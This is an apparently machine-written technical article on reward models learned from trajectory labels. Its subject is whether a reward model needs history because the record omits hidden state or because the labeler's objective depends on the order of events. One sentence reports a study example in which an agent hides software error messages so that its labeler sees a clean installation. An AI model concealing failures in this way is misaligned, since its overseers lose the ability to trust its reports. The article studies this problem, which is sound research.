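# Hidden state or history-dependent objective: why a reward model learned from labels may need the past

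## Why a reward model may need the past

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment step by step and adjusts its behavior to collect as much reward as it can. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write down the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and a simple hand-written function often produces behavior that scores well but isn't what people wanted. The usual remedy is a reward model, a function (today mostly a neural network) that learns to predict the judgments of a labeler. The labeler is a person or another model that scores or compares stretches of the agent's behavior. The reward model then stands in for the labeler during training and scores far more behavior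 than anyone could watch. Christiano and colleagues trained agents for Atari games and simulated robots with human feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions.

A reward model works from a record of the states, or the observations and actions, that the system stores. Most reward models use one step of the record at a time, but sometimes a model predicts the labels well only if it also receives the earlier steps. One reason is that the record may lack a fact about the world that the labeler could see or infer, and the earlier steps help the model infer it. Another is that the labeler may care about the sequence of events itself.

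*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, gives both reasons in a remark about training agents on the video game Minecraft. The designer has no access to the underlying state of the game world, and even with that access, a single state may not show whether the agent has met a goal such as "shear the sheep to obtain wool". MineDojo, a collection of Minecraft tasks, therefore uses a reward model that takes the last several video frames together with the goal. Either reason alone could have led to this design, which is partly why the two are easy to confuse.

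### Learning a reward from labels

Write a trajectory as a sequence of states and actions, $\xi = ((s_0,a_0),\dots,(s_{T-1},a_{T-1}))$. Its return $G(\xi)$ is its total value, and the standard assumption is that the return is a sum of step rewards:

$$G(\xi)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} R(s_t,a_t)$$

The $R$ in this formula is a Markov reward, which depends only on the current state and action. The labeler never states $R$, so the learner has to recover it from judgments about whole trajectories. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024) describes two kinds of judgment. Cardinal feedback is a single label for one trajectory, and dueling feedback is a preference between two.

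The most informative cardinal label is the return itself. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, use labels of this kind. For a Markov reward, the learner looks for the function $R'$ that minimizes the squared error over $N$ labeled trajectories:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(G(\xi_i)-\sum_{t} R'(s_{i,t},a_{i,t})\Big)^2$$

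Each label is a total for a whole trajectory, but the learner can still divide these totals among the steps because different trajectories contain the same steps in different proportions. If one trajectory spends ten steps in a zone and scores 10, another spends four steps there and scores 4, and nothing else notable happens in either, the zone is worth about 1 per step.

People find it easier to compare than to give numbers. Christiano and colleagues showed their labelers two clips, each one to two seconds long. The labeler picked one, called them equally good, or declared them impossible to compare, and the researchers discarded pairs of the last sort. To turn choices into a reward they used the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

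$$P(\xi^1\succ\xi^2)=\frac{e^{G(\xi^1)}}{e^{G(\xi^1)}+e^{G(\xi^2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(G(\xi^1)-G(\xi^2))}}$$

Here $\xi^1\succ\xi^2$ means that the labeler prefers the first trajectory. Only the difference in returns counts. Equal returns give a 50% chance, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Chess players know the idea from Elo ratings, where the gap between two players' points predicts how often one beats the other. The learner computes each return from its current guess $R'$ and adjusts $R'$ to minimize the cross-entropy between predicted and actual choices:

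$$-\sum \Big[\mu(1)\log \hat P(\xi^1\succ\xi^2)+\mu(2)\log \hat P(\xi^2\succ\xi^1)\Big]$$

The weight $\mu$ is 1 for the clip the labeler chose and 0 for the other, or 0.5 for each if they tie. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the labeler answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is clearly better.

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) restates a result of Skalse and colleagues that if the labeler sees everything and follows the Bradley–Terry model, unlimited comparisons determine the return of every possible trajectory up to one added constant. The logistic function is strictly increasing, so each choice probability corresponds to exactly one difference in returns. Adding the same constant to every return doesn't change which behavior is best.

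That result concerns the returns of whole trajectories. A problem arises when the learner tries to build those returns from separate scores for each entry in the record. Christiano and colleagues wrote their method for a reward that depends on one observation and one action, although for Atari they used the preceding four observations. In a footnote, they suggest using a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, for environments that the agent sees only in part.

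### The key and the treasure

Early and colleagues built a task in which, unlike in a sum, the order determines the result. It is simple enough to serve as the running example.

An agent moves around a square with sides of length 1. At each step it moves up, down, left or right by 0.1, with a small random error, or stays put, and an episode lasts 100 steps. Near the bottom of the square is a key zone ($x$ from 0.4 to 0.6, $y$ from 0.1 to 0.3), and near the top is a treasure zone (the same $x$ range, $y$ from 0.7 to 0.9). Each step in the treasure zone gives a reward of 1 if the agent has already been in the key zone, and 0 otherwise. The record contains the agent's $x$ and $y$ at every step but no entry for whether it has been in the key zone.

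Early and colleagues write the key as a hidden bit $h$. It starts at 0, becomes 1 when the agent enters the key zone, and never goes back:

$$h_{t+1}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the agent is in the key zone at } t\\ h_t & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}\qquad r_t=\mathbf 1[\text{in treasure zone at } t]\cdot h_{t+1}$$

The symbol $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The key changes the reward for the treasure but doesn't affect how the agent moves.

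Suppose an agent walks a loop from the starting point through the key zone, on to the treasure zone for ten steps, and back to the start. Ignoring random error, it earns 10. If it walks the loop in reverse, it occupies the same positions for the same number of steps but reaches the treasure before the key, so it earns 0. A reward model that scores each position separately must give both walks the same total. If the data contains equal numbers of each, its least-squares prediction is 5 for both, which is off by 5 every time. When comparing the two walks, the model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred, whereas a Bradley–Terry labeler would choose the first more than 99.99% of the time.

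Early and colleagues measured the same kind of gap. On the returns of unseen trajectories, a network that scored each position separately had a mean squared error of 7.76, while their best all-round model with a memory had an error of 0.39. The labels came from the programmed rule above and not from people, so the experiments show the difficulty where the rule is known for certain. They don't measure how often human labels depend on the past in this way.

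### Markov processes, hidden states and rewards over histories

Three standard models of decision-making describe where the past can enter. The basic one is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it as a tuple

$$(S, A, T, R)$$

with a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $T(s,a,s')$ for the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward function $R(s,a)$. Its defining feature is the Markov property: given the current state and action, earlier history adds nothing to the prediction of the next state and reward.

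$$P(s_{t+1},r_{t+1}\mid s_0,a_0,r_1,\dots,s_t,a_t)=P(s_{t+1},r_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes this equation as "a statement about what information the state contains". In its example, a robot has its current camera image but not its velocity. The robot can get the same image at different velocities, so the same action can lead to different places. The equation therefore fails if the state is only the image, but would hold if the state also included velocity.

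The robot's situation is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP:

$$(S, A, T, R, \Omega, O)$$

The world underneath is still an MDP, but the agent receives an observation from the set $\Omega$ in place of the state. The function $O(s',a,o)$ is the probability of observation $o$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$. Since the agent cannot know the state, the best it can do is keep a belief $b$, a probability distribution over states given everything observed so far. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the new belief in state $s'$ is

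$$b'(s')=\frac{O(s',a,o)\sum_{s}T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{P(o\mid a,b)}$$

The sum gives the probability of each new state after the action, based on the old belief. The factor $O$ gives more weight to states that make the observation likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues describe a corridor of four cells. The third cell is the goal, and the other three look alike. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and an agent that runs into a wall stays where it is. Suppose the agent is equally likely to start in any of the three plain cells, moves east and does not see the goal. Its belief, the probability it assigns to each cell, is now 0.10 for the first cell and 0.45 each for the second and fourth. After it moves east again without seeing the goal, the probability of the fourth cell rises to 0.736. The agent has seen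 only identical cells, but it can infer roughly where it is from the sequence of moves and observations. Its current belief contains all the information the history provides about the present state.

A reward model can work from beliefs too. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, replace the reward of the unknown state with its average under the belief:

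$$r_b(b,a)=\sum_{s} b(s)\,r(s,a)$$

Two histories can end in the same observation but lead to different beliefs about the hidden state, and so to different expected rewards. A model that reads only the latest observation cannot distinguish them. In the key task, someone who knows the rules and has the full list of the agent's positions can work out for certain whether it holds the key. With only the current position, they have to guess from how often agents reach that position with the key.

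The third model leaves the state in full view and changes the reward. In 1996 Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, in *Rewarding Behaviors*, described the decision process with non-Markovian rewards. It has the states, actions and transitions of an ordinary MDP, but the reward function takes the whole sequence of states so far:

$$R:S^{*}\to\mathbb R,\qquad r_t=R(s_0,s_1,\dots,s_t)$$

where $S^{*}$ is the set of all finite state sequences. Their example is a robot that should earn a reward for delivering coffee only if somebody asked for coffee beforehand. They express such rules in a temporal logic, and the simplest rule for answering a request is $G\wedge\Diamond C$: the goal $G$ holds now, and the command $C$ held at some point in the past. With "in the treasure zone" for $G$ and "in the key zone" for $C$, this is the payoff rule of the key task. Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues (2006), in *Decision-Theoretic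 Planning with non-Markovian Rewards*, add the case of a care robot that should make sure a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours.

The two departures from the MDP affect different parts of it. *Neural Reward Machines* (2024) points out that a process can fail to be Markov in its transitions, its rewards, or both. For the robot without a velocity reading, the current image is not enough to predict the next one, so the transitions are not Markov. In the coffee problem, the current state is enough to predict where the robot will be next, and only the reward depends on earlier states. The next position in the key task likewise depends on the current position and action, regardless of the key.

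### The full state, the labeler's view and the record

These definitions refer to states and observations but don't specify whose observations they are. Three viewpoints matter in reward learning, and a fact available from one can be missing from another.

The full state is every present fact about the environment that affects what happens next or what the labeler cares about. In the key task, it contains the agent's position and whether the agent holds the key. The labeler's view is what the labeler sees. A labeler who watches the whole episode sees the agent enter the key zone, but one who watches only a two-second clip that begins at the treasure has no more information about that visit than the reward model receives, unless the key is visible in the clip. The record is what the system stores and gives to the reward model, which here is a list of coordinates.

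Papers differ on where the missing information lies. Lang and colleagues study a labeler who knows less than the agent. In their example, an agent installs software and hides the error messages, so the labeler sees output with no errors and has to guess whether the installation failed. "Belief" can therefore refer to the labeler's guess about what happened as well as the learner's. Kausik and colleagues assume that the environment is fully observed and that the hidden state is in the labeler, whose mood or confidence changes while reading a text and affects the final judgment.

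| Setting | Labeler's view | Input to the learner | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early and colleagues, key task | The whole episode, in order | Position | The key, from the record |
| Lang and colleagues | Observations that may omit part of the state | Full state | Part of the state, from the labeler's view |
| Zolnouri and Cayci | Observations so far, with a correct belief | Observations and actions | Part of the state, from both |
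| Kausik and colleagues | The environment and the labeler's own reactions | Environment state and actions | The labeler's internal state, from the record |

Below, "hidden environment state" means only a present fact about the world that is missing from the record. The term does not cover a labeler's mood or anything the system stored but the labeler failed to notice.

### Two explanations for the same labels

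Suppose a labeler scores episodes of the key task and counts the treasure only if the agent has already visited the key zone. Let $x_t$ be the agent's position, and let $k_t$ be 1 if the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise.

On one explanation the labeler cares that the agent holds the key now. Perhaps the treasure is in a chest, and an agent without a key is merely standing next to it. The reward is

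$$R_{\text{hold}}=\mathbf 1[x_t\in\text{treasure zone}]\cdot k_t$$

This is a Markov reward over the full state. The earlier visit matters to the reward model only as evidence about $k_t$, so once the system stores $k_t$, the model can ignore the past.

On the other explanation the labeler cares that the agent went to fetch the key. Perhaps the labeler is training a courier that must pass through a checkpoint, and what the courier carries afterwards is beside the point. The reward is

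$$R_{\text{fetch}}=\mathbf 1[x_t\in\text{treasure zone}]\cdot\mathbf 1[x_u\in\text{key zone for some }u\le t]$$

This labeler has a history-dependent objective. Such an objective can rank one trajectory above another even when both reach the same full state with the same reward so far and continue in the same way. The rewards so far must be equal because an ordinary Markov reward can also favor a trajectory that collected more on the way. For example, two agents stand on the same spot, each with a key and no reward so far. One fetched its key and the other began the episode with it. Both walk to the treasure and stay for ten steps. Each earns 10 under $R_{\text{hold}}$, but under $R_{\text{fetch}}$ the first earns 10 and the second earns nothing.

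In the task Early and colleagues built, no agent starts with a key or loses one, so the two formulas agree at every step of every episode. They would differ only if an agent could hold the key without having visited the zone, or could have visited the zone without still holding the key.

Everyday examples can also be read both ways. In *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, Gaon and Brafman (2020) describe a reward for serving food only if someone's hands were washed earlier and nothing has dirtied them since. They class it as non-Markovian, and then suggest that the robot keep track of whether the hands are clean, which is a fact about the present. A food inspector who wants proof that the washing took place has an objective that depends on the past.

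A reward is history-dependent only relative to a choice of state variables. Gaon and Brafman write that the coffee reward is non-Markovian "if the state only records current requests and deliveries". Adding a variable for an unanswered request makes the same reward Markovian. When a reward is due only the first time a goal is achieved, Thiébaux and colleagues add one bit that records whether the goal has already been true, which turns the problem into an ordinary MDP. A more general device is the reward machine, a finite-state automaton that tracks events and sets the reward according to its current state. *RM-VLM* (2026) states that rewards that are non-Markovian over the environment states $S$ become Markovian over $S\times U$, where $U$ is the set of the machine's states.

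In the key task, whether a reward is Markov or depends on history varies with the list of variables. With position alone, $R_{\text{hold}}$ and $R_{\text{fetch}}$ both depend on history. With position and key, $R_{\text{hold}}$ is Markov, and so is $R_{\text{fetch}}$ unless the environment allows the agent to have a key without visiting the key zone. Adding a flag for "has visited the key zone" makes both Markov in any version of the environment. The full state in this example contains the position and the key but not the flag, because a past visit that left no trace is not a fact about the world's present state.

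## The view that the two cases are one problem

Whether a reward is Markov depends on which variables the state contains. One response is to add the missing variable without asking whether it belongs to the world or to the labeler. Early and colleagues take this approach. They give the reward a third input, a hidden variable $h$ that changes as the episode goes on:

$$G(\xi)=R(s_0,a_0,h_1)+R(s_1,a_1,h_2)+\dots+R(s_{T-1},a_{T-1},h_T),\qquad h_{t+1}=\delta(h_t,s_t,a_t)$$

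The rule $\delta$ updates $h$ after every step, starting from a fixed value $h_0$. In the key task, $h$ is the bit that turns to 1 in the key zone. In other tasks it could be any feature of the environment that the labeler can detect but the recorded state leaves out. It could also be a feature of the labeler, such as a preference about the order of events or a mood that earlier events have changed. Early and colleagues call the choice between these readings "a matter of taste", because the mathematical problem is the same in both. They argue that, from the agent's side, even a labeler who never intervenes is part of a larger environment.

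Their own examples mostly concern what happens in the labeler's mind. In one, a judge scores a gymnastics routine in which nobody can formally define where one move ends and the next begins. In another, the owner of a robot assistant wants different things on different days. In a third, a customer's star rating for a holiday gives too much weight to how the holiday ended.

### Why the two descriptions are interchangeable

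The case for this view is stronger than a remark about taste suggests, because each description translates into the other. Take a hidden fact about the world, such as the key, that has a fixed starting value and changes only in response to recorded states and actions. Anyone with the full record can compute it, so a reward that depends on the fact is also a reward that depends on the recorded history. Now take a labeler who cares about the sequence of events, and let $h$ be a list of everything that has happened so far:

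$$h_{t+1}=(h_t,s_t,a_t)$$

Any reward over histories is a function of this list, so it fits the formula of Early and colleagues with the list as its hidden state. Neither translation changes any labels. A list that grows at every step is of little practical use, but many objectives need only a short summary of it, which for the key task is one bit.

Abate, Almulla and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Task Automata for Reinforcement Learning Using Hidden Markov Models*, use the translation to learn a task in which an agent must bring coffee to a guest on a couch, turn on the television and climb the stairs, in that order. A finite automaton tracks the agent's progress. The agent observes its position and reward but not the automaton's state, so the environment and automaton together form a POMDP. Abate and colleagues therefore learn it with the Baum–Welch algorithm, a standard tool for models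 with hidden states. The algorithm works the same way whether the hidden state is part of the environment or part of the task.

The formula excludes some hidden facts. If some agents begin the episode with a key, or if another person can take the key away unseen, the recorded positions no longer determine $h$. In such episodes, an agent can hold the key without having fetched it, or can have fetched it but no longer hold it.

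### From one label to step rewards

Early and colleagues treat the learning problem as multiple instance learning, a branch of machine learning for data in which only groups of items carry labels. Each group is called a bag, and its members are called instances. Here the trajectory is the bag, each state–action pair is an instance, and the return is the bag's label. The simplest methods ignore the order of the instances, which suits a Markov reward. When the formula includes $h$, the order matters because earlier instances change the value of later ones.

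Their best all-round model is a long short-term memory network, or LSTM. This is a recurrent network with gates that control what its memory keeps and discards. At each step the model

1. turns the state and action into a list of features,
2. combines the features with its old memory $h'_t$ to produce a new memory $h'_{t+1}$,
3. computes a step reward from the features and the new memory.

It then adds up the step rewards to predict the return. Training adjusts the learned reward $R'$ and update rule $\delta'$, along with the starting memory $h'_0$, to minimize the squared error of the predicted returns, as for a Markov reward.

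The sum over steps is important. An older design predicted the return from the final memory alone, and Early and colleagues recovered step rewards from it afterwards by subtracting successive partial returns. This design often predicted returns well, but its step rewards could be far off because they were never part of training. In one task, the mean squared error of its step rewards was 101.8, against 0.073 for the summing model.

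Once the reward model is trained, its memory also helps the agent, which cannot tell from its position alone whether the treasure will give a reward. During agent training, the reward model resets its memory at the start of each episode, updates it at every step, and passes the agent both the reward and the memory. The agent's state becomes the pair $(s,h')$. The learned reward is Markov over this pair, so a standard reinforcement learning algorithm can maximize it.

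### Five tasks and a control

Programmed rules supplied the labels in all five tasks. Four of the tasks, Key, Timer, Moving and Charger, take place in the square with the treasure zone. In Timer, each step in the treasure zone gives a reward of −1 for the first 50 steps of the episode and +1 afterwards. In Moving, the treasure zone slides left and right. In Charger, the treasure reward depends on a charge level that rises by 0.02 for each step the agent spends near the bottom of the square. The fifth task adapts Lunar Lander, a standard benchmark, so that the craft has to spend 50 steps on a landing pad, then take off again and hover.

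For each task in the square, Early and colleagues generated 5,000 trajectories of random actions, filtered to cover a range of outcomes. For the lander, they used 9,762 trajectories from agents trained on the true reward. They trained every model ten times.

They had first tried the models on three toy problems. In each, a bag is a sequence of 10 to 20 pairs of numbers. In Toggle Switch, each pair gives the position of a switch and a value, and the value counts only if the switch is on. In Push Switch, the pair shows only whether somebody pressed a button that flips the switch, so the model has to work out the position from earlier presses. Dial replaces the switch with a dial that moves up and down by recorded amounts. Toggle Switch is the control because its record is complete.

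The table gives the mean squared error of the predicted return on unseen data. The scales differ between tasks, so only numbers in the same row are comparable. The lander figures are for returns divided by 100 and average the best five of ten runs.

| Task | What $h$ tracks | Error without memory | Error of the summing LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toggle Switch (control) | Nothing, as the record is complete | 0.030 | 0.000 |
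| Push Switch | Position of the switch | 3.337 | 0.140 |
| Dial | Value of the dial | 5.489 | 0.121 |
| Timer | Steps elapsed | 130.8 | 0.605 |
| Moving | Position and direction of the treasure zone | 22.24 | 5.307 |
| Key | Whether the agent has the key | 7.764 | 0.391 |
| Charger | Charge level | 7.783 | 0.125 |
| Lunar Lander | Steps spent on the pad, up to 50 | 2.297 | 0.501 |

The switch tasks are the cleanest comparison because they differ in little except whether the record contains the switch's position. A model without memory has an error close to zero when the position is recorded and more than a hundred times larger when it is missing. A recurrent model removes most of the difference. This is good evidence that the missing variable caused the error, but it doesn't show where the variable is, because a switch on a machine and a switch in the labeler's head would have produced the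 same errors.

In the Key task, a typical error fell from about 2.8 steps' worth of treasure to about 0.6. The older LSTM design did slightly better on returns (0.360), but its error on step rewards was ten times as large.

Agents trained with the summing model's rewards and memory came closest to the performance of agents given the true reward and the true $h$, and outperformed them in Timer and Lunar Lander. Early and colleagues found that the learned reward in Lunar Lander was higher in the upper half of the hover zone, where a craft is less likely to drop out of the bottom, which likely explains the better result there. Agents that received the true reward but no memory did poorly.

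Researchers have since changed most parts of this approach. Early and colleagues thought transformers were an unnatural fit for the problem because a transformer carries no memory from one step to the next. *PrefMoE* (2026) describes how the field moved to transformers anyway, because human preferences often depend on context over time. *RLAF* (2025) replaces return labels with automaton-generated comparisons between trajectories.

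Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) apply the idea of a bag with one label to language models in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*. They train a model to find the first error in a chain of reasoning when the only label is whether the final answer is correct. Each instance is everything up to a given step, rather than the step alone, so the input already includes the past. They also drop the sum, since one error is enough to make the chain wrong. When they used the highest error probability in the chain as the prediction for the whole chain, the model gave meaningful scores only at the last step, where the input includes all the earlier ones. To prevent this, they spread the weight over all the steps.

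### The hidden variable must be a spectator

Early and colleagues attach a condition to their claim of equivalence. Events in the environment may change $h$, but $h$ must not influence later environment states. They describe it as part of a second system that "spectates" without intervening, so a suitable name for such a variable is a spectator memory. In symbols, $h$ adds nothing to the prediction of the next state once the current state and action are given:

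$$P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t,h_t)=P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

An agent that receives $h$ as an input will behave differently with and without the key. This does not break the condition, because the key has its influence through the agent's choice of action, which the formula holds fixed.

All five tasks meet the condition, though Timer needs a small qualification. In Key, the agent moves in the same way whether or not it has the key. In Charger, a full charge makes the treasure worth more but doesn't make the agent faster. In Moving, the treasure zone never blocks or pushes the agent. In Lunar Lander, the count of steps on the pad switches the reward from landing to hovering, but the engines and gravity stay the same. Timer's $h$ counts steps, and every episode ends at step 100, so $h$ predicts when the episode will end. It doesn't affect where the agent goes before then.

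In these simulations, the key, the charge and the moving target affect only the reward, although they sound like facts about the world. The researchers could have named the key bit "the judge has seen the agent visit the lower zone" without changing a line of the simulation. Whether to call $h$ hidden state or part of a history-dependent objective is a matter of taste here, but only because $h$ does not affect how the rest of the environment behaves.

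A real key that opens a door would fail the condition. *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Wu, Liu and Zhang, 2025) describes an agent that observes only which of four areas it is in. One room is locked, and the key is in another. From the corridor, the action "up" takes the agent into the locked room if it has the key and leaves it in the corridor if it doesn't. This key cannot be in the labeler's mind, because it affects where the agent moves, and a labeler who only watches cannot affect that.

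In the same environment, the agent earns its reward by sitting on a sofa, but only after it has visited a toilet in the locked room. The visit affects the reward but not any door. The smallest reward machine for this task therefore has two states, for before and after the visit. It predicts every reward correctly but leaves out the key, which the agent needs to know about to plan. Wu and colleagues add a separate "transition machine" to track the key.

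The method of Early and colleagues could run into the same difficulty. Suppose the treasure is in a locked room and each step in the room gives a reward of 1. Every agent in the room must have had the key, so position alone predicts the return, and a model trained on the labels can reach zero error without storing whether the agent has the key. An agent at the door then couldn't use $h'$ to predict whether the door will open.

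A defender of the one-problem view can reply by citing *Learning non-Markovian Decision-Making from State-only Sequences* (2023), which argues that it is usually enough to assume Markov transitions and a non-Markovian reward, because a designer can first build a better state that makes the transitions Markov. Whatever hidden state remains then affects only the reward. Wu and colleagues do much the same in practice, inferring the transition machine first and adding its state to the observations before they look for a reward machine. In a 25-by-25 grid, this gave a reward machine with 2 states. When they skipped the step, the reward machine had 15 states when learned from 10,000 recorded episodes and 218 when learned from 1,000. So the reply works, but it requires treating hidden facts that affect the world separately before the single method begins.

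Another option is to drop the condition. *Exact Distinguishability in Non-Markovian Decision Processes* (Murjani and Patel, 2026) uses a model in which the state of one automaton sets the probabilities of everything the agent observes next, including the reward. This automaton can represent both a door key and a rule about the order of events. But the learner must now predict the environment as well as the labels.

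### The smallest reward machine that fits

In *Detecting Hidden Triggers*, Hyde and Santos (2024) treat the two cases as one problem, using automata instead of neural networks. They look for the smallest reward machine that captures the "hidden or historical features" behind a reward, without determining whether each feature is hidden or historical.

Their method starts from conflicts, which are pairs of steps with the same state, action and next state but different rewards, such as two identical moves in the treasure zone with rewards of 1 and 0. The method labels every recorded step with the machine's state before and after it, so that conflicting steps never get the same pair of labels. It finds these labels by solving an integer linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem with whole-number variables. It starts with two machine states and adds another whenever no solution exists.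 Among the solutions, it picks the one with the fewest "hidden triggers", the steps that move the machine from one state to another. In the key task, the triggers would be the moves that take an agent into the key zone.

Hyde and Santos observe a reward at every step, which makes their setting easier than learning from trajectory labels. They also assume discrete states and actions, deterministic rewards and Markov transitions. The Markov assumption means the spectator condition holds again, so the machine's state in their combined model never alters the probability of the next environment state.

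They tested the method on four office errands, with ten trials each. The method found the correct two-state machines for delivering coffee and for delivering mail, and the correct four-state machine for patrolling four rooms in order. When the agent had to deliver both coffee and mail, the machine had 3.2 states on average, because the agent sometimes settled on one order and never explored the other. The method needed between 4 and 44 trajectories per errand. Computing time was a bigger obstacle, totaling about 12,000 seconds for the patrol.

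A second set of tasks, about making breakfast, happens to show the method merging a fact about the world with a mood. Cooking gives a reward of -0.1 the first time and -0.3 the second time, because the agent "grows bored". Eating gives a reward of 1 after one round of cooking, since the meal is undercooked, and 2 after two rounds. The machine has a single state, "has cooked once", for both the state of the food and the agent's boredom, and nothing in the rewards would justify splitting it.

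The breakfast tasks also indicate how much harder it is to learn from totals, which is the kind of data a labeler provides by scoring whole trajectories. With a reward at each step, the method needed about 6 trajectories and 4 seconds of computing. When Hyde and Santos gave the summed reward only at the end of the episode, it needed about 22 trajectories and 1,103 seconds. In a longer version that included washing up, the method took 154 seconds with step rewards but found no stable solution in 100,000 seconds with totals.

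*Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) continues this work by inferring both a reward machine's transitions and the events that trigger them from sequences of states. It uses pairs of sequences that must end in different machine states.

### One method and no diagnosis

The view is practical because it lets a designer start training without first finding out why the past helps. The same model handles a missing fact, a preference about order, and a mixture of the two, as in the breakfast example. In the control task, the memory did no harm where it wasn't needed. If the aim is to predict labels for more behavior of the same kind, and $h$ is a spectator, the designer has little reason to want anything more.

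The drawback is that nobody has specified what the memory represents. It holds whatever helped to predict the labels in the training data, which may not be the key. Early and colleagues found this in a hand-made test episode where the agent enters the treasure zone without the key and stays there, for a true return of 0. The model's memory drifted from the region that represented "no key" to the region that represented "key", and the model began to predict rewards. They suspect that the model had learned to treat time in the treasure zone as a sign of having the key, because half of the training trajectories reached the treasure with the key and very few spent long in the zone without it.

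Even a memory that tracks the key zone perfectly doesn't settle whether the labeler cares about holding the key or about fetching it. Suppose the designer changes the task so that every agent starts with a key. The two kinds of labeler would now disagree about an agent that goes straight to the treasure. The trained model starts from the same $h'_0$ as before, so it predicts 0 for that agent whichever labeler supplied the training data. More episodes of the original task would not help. Murjani and Patel prove that when two models assign the same likelihood to every history a behavior policy can generate, no amount of data from that policy changes the odds between them.

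Early and colleagues ask in a footnote whether an agent should maximize a biased rating with the labeler's bias or without it, and they leave the answer to people with more relevant expertise. The answer depends on what $h$ is. An agent will fail at the task if it ignores a key it needs, but it may serve the labeler better by ignoring a bias in the ratings.

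## The view that the record is missing part of the world

One view is that a reward model usually needs the past because the record leaves out a relevant fact. On this view, the labeler cares only about the present, such as whether the agent is holding the key, and the past would no longer help the model if the designer recorded that fact.

This case is likely to be common, mainly because neither people nor machines perceive the full state. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) describes a person and a robot who observe the same events through different senses and both use the history of their observations as a stand-in for the state. In one example, a person looks all the way around two unfamiliar objects to judge whether they have the same shape. The person needs a sequence of views only because no single view shows the whole of an object, even though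 its shape is part of the present state.

Bobu and colleagues define the person's reward as a function of the state, so their framework assumes that history matters only as evidence. They don't test how often that is true. They do point out that if the robot's representation lacks something the person judges by, the robot may learn the wrong reward and then behave badly when it optimizes that reward.

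### One observation, several states

Suppose the treasure is in a locked chest. Each step at the chest gives a reward of 1 if the agent holds the key and 0 if it doesn't. Half the agents start with a key, and no agent gains or loses one. The system doesn't store who has a key, but a camera reports a glint on 80% of steps when the agent has one and on 20% when it doesn't. Bayes' rule then gives different beliefs for histories that end in the same report:

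| Camera reports so far | Belief that the agent has the key | Expected reward for a step at the chest |
|---|---|---|
| No glint, glint | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Glint | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Glint, glint | 0.94 | 0.94 |

Zolnouri and Cayci call this state aliasing. A model that reads only the latest report has to give every glint the same score. The best single score is 0.80, which is right on average but too high for the first history and too low for the last.

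The last column of the table is the average reward under the belief, $r_b$. A Markov reward has no inputs besides the state and action, so the recorded history $h_t$ can change its expected value only by changing the probability of each state:

$$\mathbb E[r(s_t,a_t)\mid h_t,a_t]=\sum_s P(s_t=s\mid h_t)\,r(s,a_t)=\sum_s b_t(s)\,r(s,a_t)$$

The formula assumes that the agent chooses its actions based only on the same record. An agent that can feel whether there is a key in its pocket might walk to the chest only when it has the key, and the walk would then be evidence of the key.

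A reward model doesn't have to store the whole history. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, give two conditions under which a summary of the history is as good as the history itself for choosing actions. Together with the current action, the summary must determine the expected reward and the probabilities of the next summary. The belief meets both conditions, but a fixed window of recent observations, such as the last few frames commonly given to a model, may not. With a window of one report, the first and last rows of the table look identical, and a longer window still misses differences that came before it. Sinha and Mahajan note that computing the belief, however, requires a model of how the world works.

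### Learning a reward from beliefs

Zolnouri and Cayci study what happens when the learner has to estimate that model too. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate the transition probabilities $P$ and observation probabilities $\Phi$ from recorded observations and actions. They use a form of expectation–maximization, which alternates between inferring the hidden states and adjusting the model to fit them.
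2. Run the belief update with the estimated model over both trajectories in every comparison.
3. Describe each trajectory by its expected features. The reward is a weighted sum of features, $r(s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\mu$, so the learner averages $\phi$ under the belief at each step and adds up the results.
4. Fit the weights $\mu$ to the labels with the Bradley–Terry model.

If the model from the first step is slightly wrong, it produces wrong beliefs, which produce wrong features, and the learner then fits the reward to those features.

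Zolnouri and Cayci contrast this setting with that of Kausik and colleagues, where the hidden state is in the labeler. Both approaches still replace the hidden state with its distribution given the history and average the reward over it. Zolnouri and Cayci's first step needs no labels, because the hidden state in their model shapes later observations. In Kausik and colleagues' model, the labeler's internal state never affects what happens next in the environment, so trajectories without labels contain no evidence of how it works.

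Their motivating example makes the boundary less clear. A chat assistant sees a user's text and clicks but not the user's goals, beliefs or mood, and Zolnouri and Cayci treat these as hidden environment state. That makes sense if the assistant is acting on the user, whose mood affects what they type next. But if the user also labels the conversation, their mood is part of both the environment and the labeler.

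### When belief errors stay small

The learner repeats the belief update at every step with a slightly wrong model, so errors could build up. Zolnouri and Cayci prove that they stay bounded if the hidden state changes unpredictably enough. They measure this with an overlap:

$$\kappa_P=\min_{s,s',a}\sum_x \min\{P(x\mid s,a),\,P(x\mid s',a)\}$$

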